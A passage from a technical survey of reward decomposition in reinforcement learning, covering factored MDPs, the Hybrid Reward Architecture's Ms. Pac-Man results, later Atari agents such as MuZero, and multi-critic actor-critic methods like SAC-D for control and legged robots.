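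A *dynamic Bayesian network* records these influences. It is a diagram with two columns of nodes, one for the variables now and one for the same variables at the next step. Arrows run from each current variable to the next-step variables that it directly affects. The next status of computer 5, for instance, has arrows from computers 4 and 5 only. Each next-step variable also has a small table of probabilities. If the administrator doesn't reboot computer 5, its table is:

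| Computer 4 now | Computer 5 now | Chance that computer 5 works next |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.95 |
| Failed | Working | 0.475 |
| Working | Failed | 0.0475 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.0238 |

The probability of a complete next state is the product of the probabilities for the individual computers. For ten computers and the action of doing nothing, the network needs 40 numbers, while a full transition table needs 1,024², or about a million. The reward is even simpler, because each of its ten components depends on one computer.

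### Why the value function does not split as neatly

Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, point out that the value function does not keep the structure of the process. The ring shows why the ten small rewards do not lead to ten small value functions.

The current reward for computer 5 depends only on that computer's current state. Its reward one step later depends on the current states of computers 4 and 5, because a failure of computer 4 can spread. Its reward two steps later also depends on the current state of computer 3, whose failure can spread through computer 4. Each further step adds one computer, so in a ring of ten, the reward nine steps later depends on all of them. The next table uses the probabilities above, assuming no reboots, to compare a fully working ring with one in which only the most distant relevant computer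 has failed.

| Steps ahead | Relevant computers | Chance that 5 works if all work now | Chance if the most distant has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

A value function adds up rewards over all future steps, so it eventually depends on every variable that directly or indirectly influences a reward, as Koller and Parr (2000) note in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*. The component values still add up exactly to the ordinary value, but each now needs all ten variables, so an exact decomposition takes ten 1,024-entry tables instead of one.

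Disconnecting the computers from each other would not fully solve the problem, because they would still share an administrator. If computer 5 fails, its future reward depends on how soon the administrator reboots it, which depends on which other computers are waiting. A component given only the state of computer 5 cannot predict this, and learning loses the guarantees that hold when every component receives the full state.

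Koller and Parr (1999) argue that many value functions are nevertheless *nearly* additive, meaning that a sum of small functions approximates them well. The ring gives some support for this, since a failure's first effect on computer 5 falls from 0.475 to 0.21 and then to 0.09 as the failure starts further away, and discounting reduces it further. However, a failed computer usually stays failed, so it keeps affecting its neighbours on later steps.

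In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) construct a family of factored MDPs in which each variable depends on a fixed number of others and the reward depends on just one variable. They prove that no compact formula of any standard kind can describe a policy that comes reasonably close to optimal for every problem in the family. The proof assumes, as is widely believed, that small circuits can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Splitting the reward could not help with these problems because they have only one reward component.

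### Fitting a sum of small functions

Guestrin and colleagues accept an approximation. They write the value of state x as

V(x) ≈ c_1 h_1(x) + … + c_k h_k(x),

where each *basis function* h_j depends on a few variables and the algorithm has to find the coefficients c_j. For the ring, they use one basis function per computer, which equals 1 if the computer works and 0 if not, plus a constant. Ten computers then need only 11 coefficients.

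One of their two algorithms finds the coefficients by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The exact optimal value function is the smallest function that satisfies

V(x) ≥ R(x,a) + γ E[ V(x') ]

for every state x and action a. Replacing V with the sum of basis functions reduces the number of unknowns to 11, but there are still 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 constraints for ten computers, one per state and action.

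The algorithm avoids listing all these constraints by using the network's structure. The expected next value of a basis function depends only on the variables with arrows into it, which for the ring means two computers. Each constraint is therefore a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables. If the constraint holds in the worst state, it holds in every state, so the algorithm needs only the maximum of that sum over all states.

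*Variable elimination* finds this maximum one variable at a time. Suppose the state has four variables, W, X, Y and Z, and the sum is

F(W,X) + G(W,Y) + H(X,Z) + K(Y,Z).

Only H and K involve Z. For each combination of X and Y, the algorithm finds the best Z and stores the result in a new function of X and Y. This removes Z from the problem, and the algorithm then removes the other variables in the same way. With true-or-false variables, this example takes 23 arithmetic operations, compared with 63 for checking every combination.

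The coefficients are still unknown, so the algorithm can't calculate the maxima as numbers. Instead, it adds an unknown for each maximum and requires it to be at least as large as every option. Guestrin and colleagues prove that the resulting program is equivalent to the original one. For four computers, the new program is bigger, with 204 constraints instead of 80. But its number of constraints grows with the square of the number of computers, while in the original program it more than doubles with each added computer. The method works less well in densely connected networks, where variable elimination can create functions of many variables.

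The second algorithm alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving the policy. Earlier methods fitted the values by least squares and gave more weight to states that the current policy visited often. Koller and Parr's 2000 paper shows how this can fail in a row of four states with rewards in the middle two. A policy of always moving right almost never visits the left end, so the fitted values there are poor and make moving left look better everywhere. The next policy always moves left, which causes the same problem in reverse. The algorithm switches between these two policies forever and never finds the best one, which moves towards the middle from both ends. Guestrin and colleagues instead minimise the largest error in any state.

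They report results on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. For the ring network, the running time of the second algorithm grew roughly as the cube of the number of computers. They could compare their approximate values with the exact optimum only for networks of up to ten computers, because they couldn't solve larger ones exactly. In these tests, adding basis functions for pairs of neighbouring computers reduced the error, and minimising the largest error beat least squares on the larger networks.

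The experiments on bigger networks measured the *Bellman error*, which is the largest difference between the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation. If the second algorithm converges, the final policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times this error. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 38 times the error, so the guarantee is weak unless the error is very small. The linear programming method has no comparably strong guarantee.

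The algorithms in these methods fit the total value directly, so the small functions are not component values. For example, the coefficient for computer 5 reflects how its status affects the rewards of all the computers. The algorithms require a reward made up of terms that each depend on only a few variables, but those terms don't have to be received as separate signals.

Kok and Vlassis's *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning* (2004) is closer to learning by component. It applies to teams of agents with individual rewards, and represents the total value as a sum over rules, each covering a few agents in particular situations. Variable elimination finds the joint action that maximizes the total value. Q-learning then updates each rule using only the rewards of the agents it covers and the values those agents expect from that joint action.

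### What makes learning faster in theory

Guestrin and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known. When an agent has to learn them, theorists often measure its performance by *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. Any algorithm that works on all MDPs with S states and A actions has regret at least on the order of √(SAT) after T steps on at least one of them. With 30 computers and 31 actions, SA is about 33 billion.

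Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, prove much smaller bounds for two algorithms that know which variables influence which. Both keep statistics for each small probability table and each reward component. At the start of an episode, one algorithm samples a plausible model of the environment, and the other picks the most favourable model that fits the data. Each then follows a policy that is close to optimal for its chosen model. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the bound on regret has the form

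Σ_i √(n_i T) + D Σ_j √(m_j k_j T).

The first sum covers the reward components, and n_i is the number of combinations of variables and actions that affect component i. The second sum covers the state variables, where m_j is the number of combinations that affect variable j, k_j is the number of values that variable j can take, and D measures how much the starting state can matter. In the ring of 30 computers, each m_j is 2 × 2 × 31 = 124, so the agent learns 30 tables of 124 rows instead of one table of 33 billion rows.

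Most of this gain comes from the factored dynamics. If the reward is split but any variable can affect any other, the second sum again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Osband and Van Roy keep only the second sum when they summarize the bound. The split reward makes the first sum small, because the agent observes each component separately and can learn from few examples what determines it. But this advantage disappears if the designer has already given the agent the reward function. Neither algorithm learns a separate value for each component, since both plan for the total reward.

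The bounds measure the amount of experience needed, not computing time. Like the earlier *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999), they assume that the agent knows the network's structure and has a planner that can find good policies. Planning can take exponentially long even when the learning problem is small. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) deals with unknown structure, and *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2020) deals with tasks that don't divide into episodes. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) also allows dynamics that factor only approximately. When the factorisation is exact, its method needs an amount of data nearly proportional to the size of the largest part of the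 transition model, which again suggests that the gain comes from the dynamics.

### SLAC: leaving out irrelevant actions

The same idea can apply to actions. *SLAC* trains a robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a movable camera. Each of the robot's actions consists of 17 numbers. Learning to control all 17 directly on a real robot would be slow and could damage it, so *SLAC* first builds a simpler set of actions in a rough simulator. Each new action has several factors, and training encourages each factor to control one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, while affecting the rest as little as possible. A safety reward discourages collisions, strong forces and abrupt movements.

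The robot then learns its tasks in the real world, with a separate value estimate for each reward term. When it learns to sweep rubbish from a table into a bag, for example, it is rewarded for looking at the rubbish, pushing it off the table, moving the base towards it and keeping the bag close, and penalised for collisions and large forces. Each value estimate receives only the action factors that seem to affect its reward term. Policy updates therefore adjust each action factor using only the rewards it appears to influence.

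The designer can specify these links, or the method can find them automatically. The robot first acts at random, and a model learns to predict each reward term from the robot's state and all the action factors. The method then hides one factor at a time and records a link between that factor and a reward term if the prediction of that term gets clearly worse. The data from the random actions also serve as the first training data, so this step needs no extra experience.

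This test can miss dependencies, for the same reason that the value function of the ring doesn't split. It checks whether an action factor affects a reward during the current action, but a component value also includes later rewards. Moving the base might not change what the camera sees now, but it could determine what the camera can see later. If so, the value for the camera reward should depend on the base factor even though the test finds no link. Leaving out such factors may still help in practice if their later effects are small compared with the noise that the extra inputs would add.

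*SLAC* compares its method with three others on four tasks. SERL learns from scratch on the real robot, RLPD combines real training with data from a simulator, and the third method transfers a policy from the simulator without further training. Each method that trained on the real robot had 50 minutes to do so. The table gives successes in ten trials after training and total safety violations during real-world training.

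| Method | Wipe whiteboard | Wipe around obstacle | Push rubbish onto tray | Sweep rubbish into bag | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| RLPD | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 130 |
| Transfer from simulator | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | – |
| SERL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The differences are large, but they reflect the whole method. Each SLAC action lasts 50 of the robot's basic time steps, so 50 minutes of training involved only about 600 decisions, whereas SERL had to learn directly with the robot's basic actions. In an ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, learning became much less efficient when the robot chose a new action at every basic step.

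Another ablation removed the training that separates the action factors, which also slowed learning considerably. But without separate factors, each reward depended on the whole action, so the researchers had to drop the split value function too. The result can't show how much either change mattered by itself.

The first stage, in the simulator, provides a cleaner comparison. Its reward combines the safety terms with terms for each action factor, which measure how well the factor controls its own part of the state without disturbing the rest. The researchers trained the robot either with a separate value function for each group of terms or with one value function for their sum. In both versions, the value functions received all the action inputs. Over three runs, the split version learned action factors that a classifier could identify much more accurately from their effects. This supports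 the claim that splitting can help neural networks even without smaller inputs, although some of the gain could come from having more parameters in total.

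## The Hybrid Reward Architecture and its Ms. Pac-Man result

The best-known success of separate value functions is an agent that played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man far better than any earlier learning program. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes the agent and its method, HRA. The method is simple, but the agent that achieved these scores also had small inputs, an altered learning target, changed reward weights and a good deal of built-in knowledge about the game. It is therefore difficult to say how much of its success came from splitting the reward.

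### A target that is easier to learn

Van Seijen and colleagues argue that a neural network learns slowly and unstably when the optimal value function is too complicated for any compact formula. They propose simplifying the target instead of changing the network. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, and two very different value functions can produce the same ranking. They call a target *consistent* if always picking its highest-valued action is optimal for the original reward, and *semi-consistent* if doing so gives a good policy but not an optimal one. HRA uses a target that is only semi-consistent, whereas Russell and Zimdars wanted their subagents to behave optimally as a group.

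The method has four steps:

1. Split the reward into parts that add up to the original, so that each part depends mainly on a few state variables.
2. Give each part its own head, which outputs a value for every action. The heads can share the earlier layers of a network.
3. Add up the heads' values in a final layer whose weights are fixed at 1, and take the action with the highest total.
4. Train each head on its own reward.

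For one transition, the loss that HRA minimises is

Σ_k [ R_k + γ max Q_k(s',·) − Q_k(s,a) ]²,

where an older copy of the network supplies the values for s'. This is local bootstrapping. A DQN with exactly the same layers would minimise

[ r + γ max Σ_k Q_k(s',·) − Σ_k Q_k(s,a) ]².

The DQN measures its error after the summing layer, so its heads can output any values that add up to the right total. HRA measures each head's error before the summing layer, so each head has to predict its own reward.

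Van Seijen and colleagues also tried the random rule, which avoids attractors. Each head then learns how much of its reward a randomly moving agent would collect. In navigation, these values still favour moving towards nearby objects, because a random walker usually reaches them sooner than distant ones. Both of HRA's main results use the random rule, although later papers often present HRA as a local-bootstrapping method.

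### The fruit-collection test

The first test uses a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each episode starts with fruit at five of them and the agent at a random position. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the agent has eaten all five or after 300 steps. The network receives 110 binary inputs, 100 for the agent's position and ten for the fruits. A hidden layer of 250 units feeds ten heads, one per fruit location, each with four outputs, one per direction.

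Van Seijen and colleagues trained HRA and DQN on this same network, using experience from a random policy, and tuned the step size and discount factor separately for each method. HRA learned clearly better.

HRA did best with the random rule, while DQN did best with its usual target, the optimal return. Training DQN to predict the value of the random policy worked no better. In that version, DQN had the same network as the winning HRA agent, the same kind of training data and, for any given discount factor, the same correct total to predict. The main remaining difference was that each HRA head received the reward for its own fruit, while DQN received only the sum. This supports the view that separate outputs can help a neural network by themselves, as in the supervised experiment by Laroche and colleagues. However, the evidence comes from one small task, and the two methods may have used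 different discount factors because they were tuned separately.

The researchers then gave HRA three kinds of knowledge about the task, one on top of the other:

- HRA+1 removes irrelevant inputs. Each head receives only the agent's position and whether its own fruit is present.
- HRA+2 also identifies terminal states. Once a fruit is gone, its head can earn nothing more, so the value must be 0 and the network doesn't have to learn it. The remaining input just marks one of 100 positions. The researchers therefore removed the hidden layer, which turned each head into a table.
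- HRA+3 also replaces the fruit rewards with *pseudo-rewards* for reaching each location. The resulting predictions are general value functions, which can predict any chosen signal under any chosen policy, an idea that HRA takes from an earlier system called Horde. They can learn the way to a location even when it has no fruit. A head copies these values if its fruit is present and outputs 0 otherwise.

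These additions brought further large gains, especially the switch to tables. But DQN performed worse when the researchers trained it with the HRA+1 network, in which each head receives input about only one fruit.

The likely reason is that the two methods learn different targets. HRA learns values under the random policy, where the value of a fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there, so a sum of ten small functions can represent the total exactly. DQN learns the optimal return, which also depends on the order in which the agent visits the fruits, and no head in the restricted network can see the other fruits. The smaller inputs therefore helped HRA, whose target splits in the same way as the inputs, but made it impossible for DQN to represent its target.

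### How the Ms. Pac-Man agent works

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets worth 10 points each while avoiding four ghosts. Touching a ghost loses the player a life. Eating a power pellet earns 50 points and briefly turns the ghosts blue, so the player can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn. Bonus fruits worth between 100 and 5,000 points appear twice per level. Clearing all the pellets starts the next level, and the game has four different maps. The known utility is the score, the sum of these points.

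The agent learns from the positions of objects rather than from the screen image. A separate program crops each frame to 160 × 160 pixels, locates the objects and records their positions in 11 binary grids of 40 × 40 cells. Ms. Pac-Man, each ghost, each blue ghost and the fruit have their own grids, and all the pellets share one. The agent also receives the direction in which Ms. Pac-Man is facing. The grids can represent about 10⁷⁷ states.

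Most of what the agent learns is how to get around the mazes. Whenever it visits a new position, it creates a general value function for that position, with a pseudo-reward for arriving there. The values lie between 0 and 1 and are higher for actions from which a randomly moving player would arrive sooner. Each function needs only a table, because the player has about 950 possible combinations of position and direction on a map. With nine actions, about 400 positions per map and four maps, the tables contain

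4 × 400 × 950 × 9 ≈ 14 million entries.

The agent learns close to 1,800 of these functions. It uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 1, so each update replaces the old entry.

To choose an action, the agent looks up the table for each object's current position and multiplies the result by a number that depends on the type of object:

Q(s,a) = Σ_o m_o G(s,a; p_o).

Here p_o is the position of object o, G(s,a; p_o) is the table entry for reaching that position, and m_o is the multiplier. A pellet uses the same table until the player eats it, a ghost switches tables as it moves, and off-screen objects contribute 0. The game has more than 150 objects, and the agent adds a head each time it finds a new pellet.

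Van Seijen and colleagues set the multipliers by hand. They describe them as equal to the reward for eating each object, but the values in their appendix only roughly match the game's scoring. Pellets have a multiplier of 10 and power pellets 50, as in the game, but every fruit has 200 and every blue ghost 1,000. Ordinary ghosts have −1,000. The game doesn't subtract points when the player loses a life, so the researchers added the ghost penalty themselves, choosing its value as a good balance between scoring and survival.

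This version's score rose quickly to about 10,000 points and then fell. As the tables filled in, the agent avoided ghosts more strongly, and when only a few pellets remained, the ghost penalties outweighed the pellets' value and the agent couldn't finish the level. To fix this, the researchers normalised the summed values of all point-earning objects to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost multiplier to −10.

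An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose one pellet and one distant ghost remain, both to the left. Moving left has a table value of 0.30 for the pellet and 0.010 for the ghost, while moving right has 0.20 and 0.005. With the original multipliers, left is worth 3 − 10 = −7 and right is worth 2 − 5 = −3, so the agent moves right, away from the pellet. If the normalisation divides the two pellet values by the larger one, they become 1 and 0.67. Left is then worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and right 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62, so the agent goes for the pellet. With a hundred pellets on the left, it would have gone left with or without normalisation.

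Two more heads handle exploration. The first adds a random value between 0 and 20 to each action during the first 50 steps, so that episodes start differently. Without it, the agent tended to repeat the same bad route. The researchers avoided ε-greedy exploration because a random move near a ghost can be fatal. The second head favours actions that the agent has rarely tried, by adding

κ √( N^(1/4) / n(s,a) ),

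where N is the total number of actions so far, n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and κ sets the size of the bonus.

### The scores

Atari games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result unless researchers vary the start of each test game. One common method begins each game with a random number of idle moves. This has no effect in Ms. Pac-Man, because the game ignores the player's input until after the idle moves end, so Van Seijen and colleagues call this method a fixed start. The other method starts from random points in games played by people.

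"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" compares HRA with A3C, an actor-critic method that learns from several copies of the game in parallel. One version of A3C received the screen pixels, and the other received object grids like HRA's.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
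| A3C with object grids | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA trained for 5,000 episodes, or about 150 million frames, while each A3C agent trained for 800 million. When the starting point varied, HRA lost 6% of its score, compared with 76% for A3C with object grids. The small drop fits HRA's design, since its tables cover every position the agent has visited, regardless of how it got there.

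A separate experiment produced the more widely quoted score of 999,990 points, the highest the game can display before the counter returns to zero. The human record at the time was 266,330. The researchers added a head that recorded the agent's actions whenever it completed a level without dying. When the agent reached the same level again, the head gave the recorded actions values high enough that the agent always followed them. Because the game was deterministic and the start fixed, the recording worked every time. The agent could therefore replay every level it had completed, and only had to complete the next one once without dying. It reached the maximum score in fewer than 3,000 episodes.

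Van Seijen and colleagues present the run as exploiting a weakness in the fixed-start test, and they say that the memory doesn't generalise. HRA had to be good enough to complete each level at least once, but the difference between the scores of 25,304 and 999,990 comes from memorisation, not from splitting the reward.

### What the A3C comparison isolates

The two A3C agents scored about the same, so the object grids alone didn't make the game easy. The control isn't quite exact, because A3C received one grid for all the ghosts and another for all the blue ghosts, which the researchers expected to help it generalise. They conclude that the game is hard because its value function is too complex for a compact formula, not because it has to be learned from pixels.

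The comparison can't show that splitting the reward solves this difficulty. A3C lacked almost everything else that HRA had: a table for every location, separate tables for the four maps, hand-set multipliers, the ghost penalty, the normalisation and the exploration heads. The researchers could have given A3C the same ghost penalty, for example, without splitting the reward. A3C was also a different kind of algorithm and used a neural network instead of tables.

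They added some parts of HRA one at a time. Without any exploration head, the agent performed very poorly. With the random head, it rose to about 10,000 points before declining. Normalisation removed the decline, and the bonus for rarely tried actions made learning faster. The discount factors mattered less, and all combinations of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for the points and the ghosts gave good results. These tests show that exploration and normalisation mattered a great deal, but every version had the split and the tables, so the tests don't show what HRA would score without them.

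A more basic problem with treating the result as evidence for learning separate reward components is that the 1,800 functions predict arrivals at places, not rewards. They would be the same whatever pellets and ghosts were worth, because the reward enters only through the multipliers, which the designers supplied. HRA learns something closer to a map than to a set of component values, and its efficiency comes from reusing that map for every object, level and episode.

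The ghost values show the difference most clearly. A ghost's component value should predict future collisions, which depend on how the ghost will move. HRA uses the table for the ghost's current position, as if the ghost would stay there, then switches to the table for its new position at the next step. It also assumes that the player will move at random. These shortcuts are useful, but the sum isn't the expected score of any policy the agent could follow.

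The agent's objective isn't the game score either. The multipliers and the ghost penalty change the weights, and the normalisation keeps changing them during play, because each remaining pellet counts for more as the level empties. An agent with a single value couldn't apply this normalisation, which is an advantage of keeping some values separate. But the normalisation needs only two values, one for points and one for ghosts, and it mainly compensates for excessive caution. Laroche and colleagues saw similar excessive caution about distant ghosts in Pac-Boy and give it as the reason for HRA's normalisation.

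The scale of the rewards could also explain part of A3C's weakness. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, whose first author, Fatemi, also worked on HRA, points out that rewards in Ms. Pac-Man range from 10 to 5,000, which makes the value function hard to learn. HRA avoids this because its tables contain only values between 0 and 1. Later agents found other ways to handle differences in scale.

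### Later agents that learn one total

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), scored almost ten times as much as HRA without splitting the reward or receiving object positions. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves from the screen images and its past actions, and then uses the model to search ahead before each move. To handle large rewards, it compresses the values that it learns with the function

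h(x) = sign(x) (√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001 |x|).

This turns 10 into 2.3 and 5,000 into 74.7, so a 500-fold difference becomes a 32-fold one.

*Agent57* (2020) describes another agent that beat HRA using pixel input. The agent keeps two value estimates, one for the game's reward and one for an exploration bonus, but it doesn't divide the game's reward into parts.

These scores aren't directly comparable with each other or with HRA's. MuZero and Agent57 used the idle-move start, which leaves Ms. Pac-Man unchanged. Many newer tests use *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action in place of its new one. Sticky actions would quickly ruin a memorised sequence like the one behind HRA's 999,990 points. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) notes that the original MuZero trained without sticky actions, while the paper's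 newer version used them.

Training budgets differ even more. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduces an agent called MEME, gives results for Agent57 after 90 billion frames, or 600 times HRA's budget. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) compares several agents after 200 million frames, much closer to HRA's 150 million. The paper's own agent adds a memory component called RISE to an improved DQN called BTR.

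| Agent | Score | Training frames | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 150 million | Fixed start |
| HRA | 23,770 | 150 million | Human starts |
| MuZero | 243,401 | – | Idle moves |
| MuZero | 230,650 | – | Human starts |
| Agent57 | 63,994 | 90 billion | Idle moves |
| MEME | 25,155 | 200 million | Sticky actions |
| DreamerV3 | 24,079 | 200 million | Sticky actions |
| BTR with RISE | 12,923 | 200 million | Sticky actions |
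| Rainbow | 3,989 | 200 million | Sticky actions |
| DQN | 3,432 | 200 million | Sticky actions |

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, also lists a MuZero score of 51,310 at 200 million steps, about twice HRA's, so an agent can beat HRA with a similar amount of training without splitting the reward. MuZero's result with human starts also shows that it wasn't only exploiting a fixed opening.

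The later MuZero and Agent57 papers also use a lower human baseline. Both give a human score of 6,952 for the idle-move start, less than half the 15,693 that van Seijen and colleagues used. HRA beats both figures, but the newer one makes it easier to claim performance "above human level".

HRA still looks efficient for its time. Rainbow, a strong general agent that appeared soon afterwards, scored less than a sixth as much with more training, though under sticky actions. But HRA's designers gave it the locations of objects and the value of each, while general agents had to learn from pixels what a ghost or a pellet was. One would expect an agent that starts with this information to need less training.

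### The split without the tables

Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to the general method. They trained a version of HRA on pixel input in six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, without object positions, maps or hand-set multipliers. They split each game's reward by its source and kept the total unchanged. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the points for eating ghosts and the points for eating pellets became separate components.

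The MD3QN paper compared three agents over three training runs each. HRA learned the average return of each component with local bootstrapping. MMDQN learned the probability distribution of the total return, without splitting it into components. MD3QN, the paper's own agent, learned the joint distribution of all the component returns with global bootstrapping.

MD3QN matched or beat HRA in all six games, but the two agents differed both in what they predicted and in which next action they assumed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Comparing MD3QN with MMDQN is more informative about splitting the reward, because both agents learned distributions. In several games, MD3QN did no better than MMDQN. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relationship between the component returns, which only MD3QN could learn, may not matter for playing these games well.

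Van Seijen and colleagues had suggested that even two or three components could help a lot, because each might need only a small part of the state. These pixel-based agents lacked that advantage because every component received the whole screen. The fruit-collection test shows that splitting the reward can help even when all heads share the same inputs, but the Atari results show that this benefit doesn't reliably carry over to larger games.

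## Separate critics in actor-critic learning for robots and control

Most of the agents described so far chose from a short list of actions, such as four directions of movement. A robot with 12 motors has to choose 12 continuous numbers many times a second, so it can't compare the values of all its options. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison because the actor outputs the action directly. A designer can split the reward by giving the critic one head per component or by training several critics, without changing the actor. Many designers use one critic for each group of related components.

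This arrangement also bases every component value on the same future behaviour, because each critic evaluates the actor's current policy. It therefore avoids the attractors caused by local bootstrapping.

### One advantage per component

Let V_i(s) be critic i's estimate of the discounted total of component i from state s under the current policy. When the agent receives the reward r_i and lands in s', the critic's error is

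δ_i = r_i + γ V_i(s') − V_i(s).

A common method, generalised advantage estimation, adds this error to the later ones, with less weight on each further step:

A_i = δ_i(t) + γλ δ_i(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_i(t+2) + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. The actor then learns from the weighted sum Σ_i w_i A_i. The same sum for the errors is

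Σ_i w_i δ_i = Σ_i w_i r_i + γ Σ_i w_i V_i(s') − Σ_i w_i V_i(s).

The first term on the right is the ordinary reward. If the critics are exact, Σ_i w_i V_i is the ordinary value, because all the critics evaluate the same policy. The right side is then the error of an ordinary critic, and the weighted sum of the advantages is the ordinary advantage, so the actor gets the same training signal with or without the split.

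Separate critics can produce different policy updates from a single critic because learned critics are not exact. With λ = 1, the advantage is the observed return minus the critic's estimate for the current state. Subtracting any function of the state leaves the expected policy update unchanged, so better critics only reduce noise. With smaller values of λ, critic errors can also bias the expected update.

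### SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues describe how to split the critic in many actor-critic algorithms. The designer gives the critic one output per reward component, trains each output on its own reward with the algorithm's usual update, and uses the weighted sum of the outputs to improve the policy. SAC-D applies this method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm whose critics estimate action values. They mainly wanted to diagnose faulty agents, partly by measuring each component's influence on the agent's choices, so they aimed to match SAC's performance rather than improve on it.

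SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which favours policies that stay somewhat random and so keep exploring. SAC-D treats this bonus as one more component with its own head. The component's reward is −γα log π(a'|s'), where α sets the size of the bonus.

SAC also trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, because an actor that seeks high values will exploit any overestimate. With separate components, SAC-D finds the network with the lower composite value and takes all the component values from that network. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately can give a total below both networks' totals. Suppose one network values two components at 6 and 2, and the other values them at 3 and 4. The totals are 8 and 7, so SAC would use 7, but the lower component values add up to only 3 + 2 = 5. Taking the minimums separately underestimates because it swaps a minimum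 and a sum, much as local bootstrapping overestimates by swapping a maximum and a sum.

The heads share hidden layers, so a change that helps one component's predictions can harm another's, and a component with large errors can dominate training. To reduce these problems, MacGlashan and colleagues used conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. At each step, CAGrad reweights the components' gradients to maximise the improvement in the component that improves least. SAC-D applies CAGrad only to the critics. The weights in the composite value stay the same, so the actor still optimises the stated utility.

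MacGlashan and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard control tasks: Lunar Lander, an easy and a hard version of Bipedal Walker, and five tasks with simulated bodies (Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker 2D, Ant and Humanoid). They kept SAC's published settings and trained each method ten times per task.

The naive version, which took separate minimums and did not use CAGrad, scored significantly worse than SAC overall. With both corrections, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC, although its results varied more. SAC and the corrected versions differed little on all but two tasks.

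SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. The researchers had collected experience and trained the networks on separate machines, so a difference in timing could have changed the training data. They repeated the comparison with exactly one training step per environment step, and SAC-D was still ahead after a million steps. Smaller inputs or a different utility cannot explain the gain, because all the heads received the same inputs and the total reward was unchanged. The gain could still have come from CAGrad as much as from splitting the reward, since CAGrad needs several components.

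On Ant, SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than SAC. Ant episodes rarely end early, so the critics had few examples of termination to learn from, and termination cuts off every future reward at once. Suppose the critics predict 100 future points for forward progress and −40 for control cost, and the episode suddenly ends. A single critic is wrong by 60, but the separate heads are wrong by 100 and 40, so the total squared error is 11,600 instead of 3,600. MacGlashan and colleagues think partial cancellation like this protected SAC. Removing termination from the task made the gap much smaller. CAGrad also restored performance, by giving less weight to the components with the largest errors.

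CAGrad is expensive. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26.

Separate critics also let a designer change the weights during training without making the value estimates obsolete. Early in training on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the penalty for falling had so much influence that agents tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it towards 1. Over ten trials, this significantly increased forward progress early in training, and the agent ended up with almost exactly the original utility. A single critic could follow the same schedule but would have to keep relearning its values as the weights changed.

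### Several critics for legged robots

Researchers who train legged robots mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience, often from thousands of simulated robots at once, and limits how far each update can change the policy. Most implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

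Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *RobotKeyframing*, trained a four-legged robot to reach given positions or poses at given times. The rewards for hitting these targets are sparse, because they arrive only at the specified moments. The rewards for smooth and natural movement are dense, because they arrive at every step. Suppose an episode has T steps and a single target at the end. A longer episode then adds more style reward but no more target reward, so the best balance of weights depends on T. To avoid retuning the weights, Zargarbashi and colleagues use one critic each for targets, style and smoothness, and normalise each advantage before adding them up:

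A = Σ_k w_k (A_k − μ_k) / σ_k,

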